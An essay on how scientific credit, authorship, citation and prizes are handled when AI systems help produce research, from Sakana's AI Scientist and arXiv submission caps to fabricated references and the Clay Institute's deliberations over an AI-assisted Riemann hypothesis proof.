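Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, ran a stricter test with human reviewers earlier that year. Its AI Scientist system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the code to test it, explores many variants of the experiment, and drafts the paper. With the organizers' consent, Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be machine-made, but not which ones. One of Sakana's three scored 6, 7 and 6, an average above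 the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

This was a modest success. Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger batch. Workshops at the conference accept most of what they receive, and the company judged that none of its papers met the standard of the main conference. The system had also credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 textbook instead of to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. Staff found and disclosed the error, which is work an author must do under the fourth criterion. *Nature* published an account of the system in 2026, with the system's human developers as the authors.

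Agents have since taken over some of that checking. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that wrote and reviewed 936 studies. The agents also recorded which output file each of 1.92 million published figures came from. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The result on originality resembled that of Agents4Science. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026), the studies were rigorous, but the agents still needed human guidance.

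AI agents can therefore increasingly do one part of accountability, which is to investigate a question and correct the answer. But accountability also requires having something to lose. A scientist who publishes a careless proof may lose a job offer or a grant, while a model has no such stake. Outsiders may not even be able to ask the model a question, because a lab can retire it or, as with the one that solved Navier–Stokes, never release it.

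### When the author is a company

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. COPE's legal objection to AI authors doesn't apply to a company, which can hold copyright, declare a conflict of interest and issue a correction, and also has a reputation to lose.

ICMJE allows a group's name on a byline only if whoever submits the paper identifies the members who take credit and responsibility for it, and each of those members meets all four criteria. A company name alone doesn't satisfy this. It would also break the rules of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, whose 2027 call for papers says that "all listed authors must be human".

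The practical difficulty is that readers have no named person to ask why the construction works or why a definition takes the form it does. Lean checks only the logic of the proof. Two outsiders, Lei and Ren, did much of the explaining.

The staff who steered the agents also lose out, because the byline gives them nothing to show a future employer. The dispute made Bubeck and Brown known, but not most of their colleagues. The arrangement is convenient for the company, which gets all the recognition.

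There is a fair argument for a collective byline, because a result like this depends on the people who built the model as well as those who ran it, and picking out five of them would be arbitrary. But OpenAI handled credit better in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which also had the company as author but ended with a list of the staff who did each part. A similar list could include outside mathematicians who advised on a proof or checked it, along with what they did.

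### Blame without praise

Journals make people fully responsible for what their AI tools produce, but Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that people often don't deserve praise when the output is good. Credit for a good result normally takes skill or effort, while someone can deserve blame for a bad one just by being careless, such as by publishing a text without checking it. Users therefore deserve less praise as a model does more of the work, but they are still responsible for checking it.

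A mathematician who types one sentence and gets back a correct proof has done little that anyone would admire, but would be entirely at fault for publishing an incorrect one unread.

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm made a related argument about work in general in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021). They argue that how much an achievement counts depends on the value of the outcome, how far the person brought it about, and how much effort or sacrifice it took. Automation can raise the value of the output while weakening the person's connection to it, which leaves an achievement that nobody can properly claim.

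The argument is strongest for the one-sentence prompt and weaker where people contributed in other ways. Buckmaster and Alpöge, for example, had to choose a method and recognize which of the machine's attempts were worth pursuing. Scientists have also long earned credit for choosing good questions. But readers can't easily tell from a finished paper how much of this work anyone did.

*Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), by Brian Earp and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about someone who produced a beneficial or harmful text with a standard language model, with a model personalized on that person's earlier writing, or without AI, and rated how much credit or blame the person deserved.

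For beneficial texts, people generally gave more credit to the user of a personalized model than to the user of a standard one. For harmful texts, the type of model did not significantly affect blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for using either kind of model than for using none.

This fits the asymmetry in one respect, because users got some credit for the past effort stored in the personalized model, but that effort did little to change the blame. The participants were members of the public who responded to short stories about ordinary writing, so the experiment can't show how a hiring committee would judge a theorem.

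Authorship rules don't produce the outcome the philosophers recommend. They put all the blame on the human authors, who also get all the formal credit because only their names are on the byline.

### The penalty for disclosure

Disclosure is supposed to correct this by telling readers how much the machine did. But in 13 experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who said nothing. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found that readers also rated the same creative writing lower when a label attributed it to AI.

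Schilke and Reimann also found that people whose AI use came out through someone else lost more trust than those who admitted it. So the choice depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose disclosing costs an author d in reputation, exposure costs e, and the chance of exposure is q. An author who cares only about reputation will keep quiet whenever

q · e < d.

If being caught hiding AI use harms researchers twice as much as disclosing it, those who hide it are better off on average as long as the chance of being caught is below one half. For a competently edited paper, that chance is probably far lower.

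Few papers disclose AI use. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, searched about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1 percent, disclosed it. Some of the other papers surely involved no AI, or only copy-editing that needs no disclosure, but the study also found AI writing growing quickly across disciplines. AI writing was no less common in journals with an AI policy than in those without one.

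The experiments mostly concerned workplaces, classrooms and creative writing. Readers may care less about how someone found a theorem when a computer has checked it. But committees that reward authors for their own contribution would give them more reason to hide their use of AI. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects that once committees use AI disclosures to judge people, authors will write them carefully, "maybe in a misleading way or worse".

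### Should papers name AI systems as contributors?

The best case for naming AI systems as authors starts with accuracy. If a model found the decisive step, a paper that lists only people credits them with something they did not do. Listing the model by name and date would also let later researchers find every paper that relied on a particular version, if that version turned out to make a certain kind of mistake.

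An AI system that cannot be held accountable for a paper could still get credit for its work, because accountability can be a separate role. In 1997, Drummond Rennie and colleagues proposed that medical journals replace authors with contributors, each with a stated task, and guarantors, who vouch for the whole paper. Under that scheme, a paper could credit a model with finding a proof while a human guarantor took responsibility for the paper. Journals also list authors who died before publication, so they already accept some who cannot answer questions.

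A dead author, unlike an AI system, was answerable for the work while doing it, and usually has living co-authors who still are. More importantly, listing a model as an author would benefit the company that sells it, because every database of papers would advertise the product for free. It would also give people an excuse when something fails. Even acknowledging a model fits poorly with ICMJE's rules, which advise editors to require written permission from anyone a paper thanks, because thanks can imply endorsement.

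Most of what supporters of naming AI systems want doesn't require making them authors. A standard statement of which model did which task, kept separate from the author list and just as easy to search, would record the AI's contribution and help trace its errors. It would not remove the penalty for honestly disclosing AI use. STOC's small remedy is to suggest an "AI methodology" paragraph in every paper, even if it only says that the authors used no AI. When every paper has the paragraph, including it no longer singles anyone out.

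### Rules for cheap papers

A byline signalled ability partly because papers took a lot of work to write. STOC's programme committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that authors can now make progress on important problems without understanding them. The committee had seen submissions rise by 50 and 66 percent in a year at two sister conferences, and triple to 60,000 at ICLR.

STOC 2027 lets each person be an author on at most five submissions. Reviewers see authors' names, which many computer science conferences hide. The organizers post every submission publicly, which discourages people from sending in unfinished drafts. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they say how they used them.

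The most original rule is in STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, which require at least one author to appear on camera and explain the paper for 20 to 30 minutes. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. Reviewers need not watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and the conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. The rule restores work mainly for people who don't understand their own proofs, since they have to learn a proof before they can explain it, while someone who already understands it can explain it in an afternoon. An author could still rehearse a script that a model wrote, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions.

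The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new policies. STOC's public list has 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the limit. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

arXiv also limited quantity. Since 1 October 2026 each person may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out better rules. Submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latest month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) of 404 Media that a relatively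 small proportion of authors were sending in many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's.

arXiv had already tried punishment. In May it announced a one-year ban for people who submit careless AI-generated work, and a report in Inside Higher Ed (2026) questioned whether its staff could enforce such a rule at that scale. A cap is easier to enforce because nobody has to judge the paper.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152. That is 4 percent more than in September. The cap may still have held the number down, since October is usually a busy month for arXiv. But it was unlikely to cut the total by much, because if only a few people submit many papers, most of the growth comes from people who submit one or two. The cap also applies only to the person who submits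 a paper, not to all its authors, so large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

The scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the cap. She argues that it ties the pace of published science to the spare time of volunteer moderators, even though people using AI can now do sound work much faster. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which gives authors a reason to be careful but means that a moderator's mistake uses up half of a productive researcher's monthly allowance.

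Neither cap changes the reason people write so many papers, which is that employers count them. Fortnow quotes the saying that "Deans can't read but they can count", and adds that computer scientists often count as well. To address this in hiring, a group of theory faculty has proposed that committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, alongside any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example in a blackboard talk where the audience can interrupt.

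The practice of judging researchers on a few selected papers is older than the AI boom. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, reports that every hiring committee she has served on asked for three papers, and that the German and Dutch research funders judge track records on a few chosen publications. When only the best three count, a fourth thin paper does not help its author. The practice is far from universal, and only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for used it.

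The rule makes each of the three papers matter more, which could intensify the race to solve famous problems. Fortnow also asks whether committees would reward good prompting and access to the more expensive models. A blackboard talk doesn't settle that, because a candidate can learn a proof thoroughly after a machine has found it. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell University, asks committees to decide now which kinds of work they will value and to say so in this year's job advertisements, since students are already choosing what to work on.

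## Do citations still reach the people whose work an AI used?

Hiring committees can see who wrote a candidate's best papers. They learn about the earlier researchers behind those papers mainly from the references.

When an author uses something from an earlier paper, they list that paper in the references. Indexes such as Google Scholar and OpenAlex match the reference to a record and add one to the earlier paper's citation count, which committees and funders treat as evidence of influence. Credit therefore depends on the author knowing where an idea came from. Someone who learned a method from a paper usually knows its source. But a language model stores what it learned from millions of papers as numerical parameters, with no list of sources attached, so a scientist who gets an idea from a model may not realize that it is someone else's.

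AI can fail to credit the people whose work it used by giving an idea without its source, inventing a source, or citing an already famous paper instead of theirs.

### Ideas without sources

Models rarely give references unless asked. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models in four academic fields, and none produced formal citations when the prompt did not ask for them.

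Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, measured how often an AI's research ideas belong to somebody else. They asked 13 experts in language processing to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to search for the original work. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of the documents, all research proposals, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 14 were examples that other researchers had published to show what AI could do, including ten papers by an early version of the AI Scientist.

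The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that a significant part came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the researchers who wrote the earlier papers and adjusted the scores based on their replies. Twelve of the 50 documents (24 percent) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. Six more scored 4 or 5, but Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the earlier researchers. Confirmed cases were more common among the showcase examples (5 of 14) than among the fresh proposals (7 of 36).

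One AI-written showcase proposal described a "resonance graph" that corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper, whose authors confirmed the match. Expert reviewers in an earlier study, who hadn't been told to look for copying, had missed it. They had generally rated the AI's proposals as more novel than those written by people.

Software did little better, and the hard part was finding the original. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Given both a proposal and its source, a model detected the copying 89 percent of the time. When it had to find the source first with an academic search engine, it succeeded 51 or 69 percent of the time, depending on the model. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals they tested.

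The experts examined no proposals by people, so the study doesn't show that AI copies more than scientists do. The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which may have raised their scores, and source authors lowered four of those scores by two points or more. But some cases were confirmed, and a scientist who had carried out one of those proposals would have published another group's method without knowing it.

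### Papers that do not exist

When someone does ask for references, a model can make them up, because a plausible title with plausible authors is easy to generate.

The largest count of invented references comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references never match a database because of formatting problems or gaps in the index, so the team counted only the excess over the share that went unmatched before language models became common. They estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. By August of that year, the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a server for social science papers.

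Other researchers checked conference and journal papers for fabricated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Software flagged references whose titles had no close match in the databases, and the researchers checked the 2,950 flagged papers by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) did similar work on SIGCSE, a symposium on computing education. GPTZero, a company that sells a detection tool, scanned papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In biomedicine, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers. Retraction Watch described it in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

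| Where | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 20 papers with an invented reference in 2024 (0.28%) | 275 papers in 2025 (2.59%) |
| SIGCSE | 3 invented references in 2025 | 17 in 2026 |
| NeurIPS | no earlier count | 51 of 4,841 papers in 2025 (1.1%) |
| Biomedical papers | 1 paper in 2,828 in 2023 | 1 in 277 in early 2026 |

These methods differ too much to compare the rows, but each field with two counts shows a steep rise. Reviewers have not kept up with the increase. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found non-existent references in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. Zhao and colleagues traced biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85 percent of the invented references remained.

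The rates of invented references are low given how many scientists write with AI. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89 percent of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. So most people who use these tools list papers that exist. An invented reference also doesn't prove that AI wrote the paper. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can copy a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

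Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, want any paper with an invented reference retracted. Topaz would retract a paper only if the invented references are central to its conclusions, and notes that 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two such references. For giving credit, checking earlier is the better remedy. A journal can look up every cited title before it sends a paper to reviewers, when the author can still replace the invented source with the one that deserved the citation.

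### Citations that go to the famous

Even invented references favour well-known scientists. Some name people who don't exist, but Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers matched to the others had 69 percent more publications than researchers cited in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers, which matters more because real references outnumber invented ones by hundreds to one.

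Andres Algaba and colleagues tested this tendency in a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*. They hid the references in recent machine-learning papers, asked models to supply them from memory, and compared the answers with the original references. The models favored highly cited papers even more than people did. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports from the same experiments that the models also preferred recent work, short titles and prestigious venues.

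*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which six models rewrote the citation sentences in 1,746 language-processing papers containing more than 132,000 citations. The models again over-cited popular papers, but this time they preferred older work, so the effect of a paper's age seems to depend on the models or the task. The preference for popular and older papers was strongest where an author was contrasting their work with someone else's, which is where people more often cite recent, little-known papers.

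An example with invented numbers shows why a modest extra preference adds up. Two equally useful papers have 90 and 10 citations. If people cite in proportion to existing counts, the smaller paper gets 10 percent of new citations, and the ratio stays at nine to one. Now suppose a model chooses in proportion to the count raised to the power 1.2. The smaller paper's share becomes

1/(1 + 9^1.2) ≈ 6.7 percent,

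which is a third less. The gap then widens, so the next round of citations gives the smaller paper a lower share still. This is Merton's Matthew effect with a stronger push.

Models have one benefit for researchers outside the citing authors' circle. Liu and colleagues measured how closely citing and cited authors were linked through shared co-authors, and found that people often cite within their own circle, while models cite more distant researchers. A little-known scientist may therefore lose citations from strangers who rely on a model, while an established one with few connections to the citing authors may gain some.

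### The Erdős problems

The same models can also restore credit by finding earlier work. The mathematician Paul Erdős left a large collection of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, his example was an Erdős problem that the model had "solved" by finding that someone had solved it 20 years before.

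That was a fair description. Mark Sellke, a colleague, then reported that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", eWeek reported. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

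The model had found mathematicians' results that even a specialist had missed, but the announcement credited the model with their work. Weil could have avoided this by asking whether the model had written the solutions or found them, which didn't require understanding the proofs.

Literature search has remained one of the most useful applications of AI in mathematics. By a tally that Terence Tao started, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved in the months that followed, mostly by finding existing work. Finding existing work is also where the plagiarism checkers failed in Gupta and Pruthi's tests. A lab that can search the literature this well before claiming a discovery has little excuse for missing a published source.

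### A result that named its sources

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a result on the Riemann zeta function, a formula closely connected to the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, still unproved at the time, says that all inputs of a certain kind that make the function zero lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of these inputs do. An unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent.

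Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) names the people it built on. It traces the line of research to Montgomery's 1973 work, lists the four mathematicians who later removed an assumption from that work (Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh), and says that Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. It also says which step was new. Claude's agents downloaded 54 papers from arXiv to check that nobody had already found the result. Dan Goldston, one of the four, and Brian Conrey, another expert in the field, examined the paper before publication.

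James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, said that the post was "remarkably restrained in avoiding overhyping" and gave due credit to earlier work, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. He also thought the AI had made "a genuinely interesting mathematical contribution". Naming six predecessors did not lessen admiration for the company, and it let experts see what the model had added.

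OpenAI's public announcement on Navier–Stokes left out Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the experts who accepted its proof about Yang–Mills, the theory of the strong nuclear force, said that it did not properly credit earlier work. The comparison makes Anthropic look a little better than it should, because Anthropic's result clearly built on published work and no rival team was about to announce. Searching 54 papers can show that a theorem is probably new, but not that the paper credits all the work it relied on. Still, the steps Anthropic took required little effort, and the most useful was showing the paper to a person whose work it used.

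### Who made AlphaFold possible

Good citing practice can still leave most contributors without credit. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, the archive Hill and Stein used to study scientific races. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, called the archive one of the things that made it possible, according to *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024).

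The AlphaFold paper's abstract, reprinted in *Bridging AI and Science* (2024), acknowledges the "enormous experimental effort" behind the known structures of around 100,000 proteins, each of which could take months or years to determine. But a biologist who uses a predicted shape cites AlphaFold. The paper had more than 10,000 citations by March 2024, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024).

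Nobody is at fault for this, since no paper can list 100,000 references, and citing the archive as a whole adds nothing to an individual depositor's record. Even if credit did reach the depositors, each one's share under the Shapley value would be tiny. If the archive and the algorithm are treated as two indispensable contributors, each earns half the credit. Splitting the archive's half equally among 100,000 structures gives each one part in 200,000, which is a twentieth of a citation if the paper is cited 10,000 times. The experimenters were essential as a group, but leaving out almost any one of them would not have affected the result.

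*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) finds that the rate at which people determined protein structures by experiment hardly changed after July 2021, when researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures almost overnight. Researchers seem to use the predictions to help with their experiments. If missing out on citations had hurt experimenters a lot, they might have stopped doing experiments. One likely reason they continued is that they earn credit separately, by publishing a paper on each structure they solve.

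Scientists in fields without an archive like the Protein Data Bank have a harder choice, because building one takes years and a lab that trains a model on the data may get most of the attention. Every entry in the Protein Data Bank has its own identifier, so a lab could publish the list of entries it trained on, and an index could count training use separately from citations. This would not increase each depositor's share of the credit, but depositors could show a committee that their work was used to train the model.

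### What using AI does for a scientist's career

AI also changes how many citations its users receive. Hao, Xu and colleagues compared scientists who used AI with those who didn't, across 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). A language model identified the papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and it agreed well with human experts on a sample. It found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

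Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. They also led their first project after 7.33 years instead of 8.70. Hao and colleagues treated the last author as the project leader, as is customary in most of these fields.

Collectively, the AI papers covered less ground. The researchers turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a sample of papers p₁, …, pₙ with average position c, they defined the range of topics, or "knowledge extent", as

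KE = maxᵢ ‖pᵢ − c‖,

the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. A measure that depends on one outlying paper is fragile, but a second one, which uses the whole distribution, pointed the same way. Papers that built on the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite each other, a sign that people were working on similar things without engaging with one another. The best predictor of where AI went was the availability of data.

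The career figures don't show how taking up AI would affect a particular scientist. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage for AI users when they compared people with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish cause. Ambitious scientists in well-equipped laboratories may be the first to try new tools. The career analysis also counts anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI user, so the AI group would look prolific even if AI had no effect. If each paper had a 0.75 percent chance of using AI regardless of who wrote it, someone with 30 papers would have a 20 percent chance of being in the AI group, compared with 2 percent for someone with 3 papers.

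The promotion analysis also leaves out scientists who were still publishing after 2022, so it mostly describes older forms of machine learning. The evidence on language models is preliminary.

Studies of how AI affects the range of research topics conflict less than they seem to. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to greater novelty and more citations, but individual papers can be novel even while research as a whole concentrates in fewer areas. Hill and Stein have better evidence on cause, because AlphaFold's predictions arrived suddenly and covered many proteins that had no known structure. Basic research on those proteins rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to proteins whose structure scientists already knew. In this case, AI drew researchers to neglected subjects by supplying the missing data.

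A scientist choosing a project can reasonably expect AI skills to help, but not to bring five times the citations. Citations are spread more unequally among AI papers than among other papers, so the average overstates what a typical AI paper receives. Rivals are also most likely to run the same tools on the same data in the areas where AI works best, and a team that comes second there may do worse than one that studies something else. Junior scientists face an extra difficulty because AI projects had about two junior members on average, compared with nearly three on other projects.

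Researchers who work on a question with little data have fewer chances to publish quick papers, but they also face less competition. They may end up building the data set that others train on, and would benefit from publishing it as a separate paper so that users have something to cite.

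## Who wins a prize for a result that an AI helped to find?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician from the Navier–Stokes dispute, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution since 2000. The institute now has to decide who, if anyone, should get the money.

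### Who did what in the Riemann proof

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. One way to state it uses a weighted count, which adds log p for every whole number up to X that is a power of a prime p. For example, 7, 8 and 9 add log 7, log 2 and log 3. The total is about X, and the hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the error never grows much faster than √X. For X = 1,000,000, the total is about 999,587, so the error is about 413, while √X is 1,000.

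Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper in ordinary mathematical English. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several different checking programs had confirmed every step. The proof takes up more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, so reading it at 20 pages a day would take more than 34 years.

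*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a statement about the work on Alpöge's website. By his account, Alpöge chose the direction. He decided that he and Claude would combine two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, and he found the corresponding harder setting. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

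He gave one example of Claude's contribution. The argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, a Russian mathematician who in 1969 found a simple way to prove a version of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. Stepanov limited the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that is zero at each of them many times over, as x³ is zero three times over at x = 0. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so if each of N solutions counts as m zeros, then

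N · m ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m.

A larger m gives a tighter limit. But counting repeated zeros depends on taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Claude proposed using a chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another, with each lift corresponding to one repetition. Surprisingly, the chain has length √X, which grows without limit as X does.

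This account comes from Alpöge alone, and he has conflicting interests. As an Anthropic employee he has a reason to praise Claude, but as a candidate for a $1 million prize he has a reason to stress his own part. A log of his sessions with Claude would be better evidence.

In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude, asked to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis, had failed, though it produced the partial result about the zeta function's zeros. Comparing that attempt with November's gives only a rough idea of how much Alpöge's guidance mattered, because the model may have improved in between and the available mathematics had advanced. Alpöge's timeline of the work starts on 6 October with a result that OpenAI had just announced and ends 41 days later.

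A human rival, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a draft proof of about 940 pages without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's statement. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced the draft a few hours after that statement. Masullo says it is far from ready.

### What the Clay rules require

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, which its directors adopted in 2018, sets out a slow procedure.

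1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute must publish a complete solution. It needs named editors, a published refereeing process and a place in MathSciNet, the main index of mathematical papers. The institute can relax these conditions if experts advise that the solution is probably correct.
2. At least two years must pass after publication, during which the solution has to survive rigorous examination.
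3. The solution must achieve "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". The institute judges this from independent papers and books about it, conference discussions and other awards.
4. If the institute thinks the solution merits a detailed look, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area.
5. The institute then decides whether to pay one person, divide the prize among several solvers or their heirs, or pay nobody.

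Alpöge's Lean files don't start the two-year wait, because no journal has refereed them. If a journal published a written version at the end of 2027, the earliest possible award would be at the end of 2029. Because the wait starts at publication, not at the announcement, Masullo's proof could in principle qualify before Alpöge's if he repairs it and a journal publishes it sooner.

The institute also promises to pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior to the solution". If it does, the institute can name the earlier work in the prize citation or recommend that its author share the award. This approach is much closer to the Shapley value than to the priority rule, and it fits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's part in the Navier–Stokes proof almost exactly. For the Riemann hypothesis, the institute would have to consider Stepanov's work and perhaps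 OpenAI's October result.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* allow any "person" to win, apart from the institute's own directors and scientific advisers and what US tax law calls disqualified persons, who are mainly a foundation's large donors and managers, their families and companies they control. The rules don't define a person or require a human being. Claude could not win, since an AI system is not a person in law and could not own the money. Whether a company could win is less clear, because the tax provision treats companies as persons but the rules also mention a solver's heirs, which companies don't have. The institute has sole authority to interpret the rules and says it will give no further guidance, so a lab cannot ask in advance whether an AI-made proof would qualify.

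The institute will not consider supplementary material that an author submits. This rule stops hopeful authors from sending endless corrections to their own proofs, but it works badly for proofs made with AI, where the most useful evidence about credit is the log of prompts and answers. Alpöge could not send in his log. He would have to publish it with the paper, or the institute would have to seek it out in its own investigation.

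The institute can decline to award a prize if it can't determine whether a solution is correct, whom to credit or whether an award would be appropriate. It doesn't have to explain its decision to the people concerned, and its deliberations stay secret for 50 years unless its directors and advisers agree to release them. So the first ruling on an AI-made proof may give other prize committees little guidance.

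### The institute's position in December

The institute has not chosen a recipient. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC at the start of December, "We haven't decided", and said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". The institute added that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The word "required" implies that payment must wait until people understand the proof, though the institute did not say so outright. It also said that the principles behind the rules still hold, and that they concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

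This goes further than the rules, which require acceptance but don't mention understanding. In 2018 the difference hardly mattered, because mathematicians accepted a long proof when enough experts had understood it. Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, another problem about whole numbers, shows why the rules require acceptance. A refereed journal published it in 2021, nine years after he released it, but most number theorists who had studied it were still unconvinced. It would have met the conditions on publication and waiting time, but not the one on acceptance.

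Lean now gives mathematicians another reason to accept a proof. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts still have to check that the theorem in the Lean file is the one it is meant to be. This is quick for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement takes a few lines and Lean's shared library already contained a definition of it. If acceptance meant only confidence that the theorem is true, mathematicians could have accepted the proof within days, and there would be little left to test during the two-year wait.

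Mathematicians may also understand the 250,000-page argument sooner than expected for its length, because Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively. On 1 December Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, gave a talk about it to hundreds of mathematicians, who almost overfilled the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

### Perelman and OpenAI

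The institute has offered a Millennium Prize to only one person, the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman. He proved the Poincaré conjecture, which characterizes the three-dimensional sphere, in papers he posted on arXiv in 2002 and 2003. The papers total fewer than 70 pages, and he never submitted them to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote out the details in three accounts, each hundreds of pages long, and by 2006 experts broadly agreed that the proof was correct. The institute offered Perelman the prize in March 2010.

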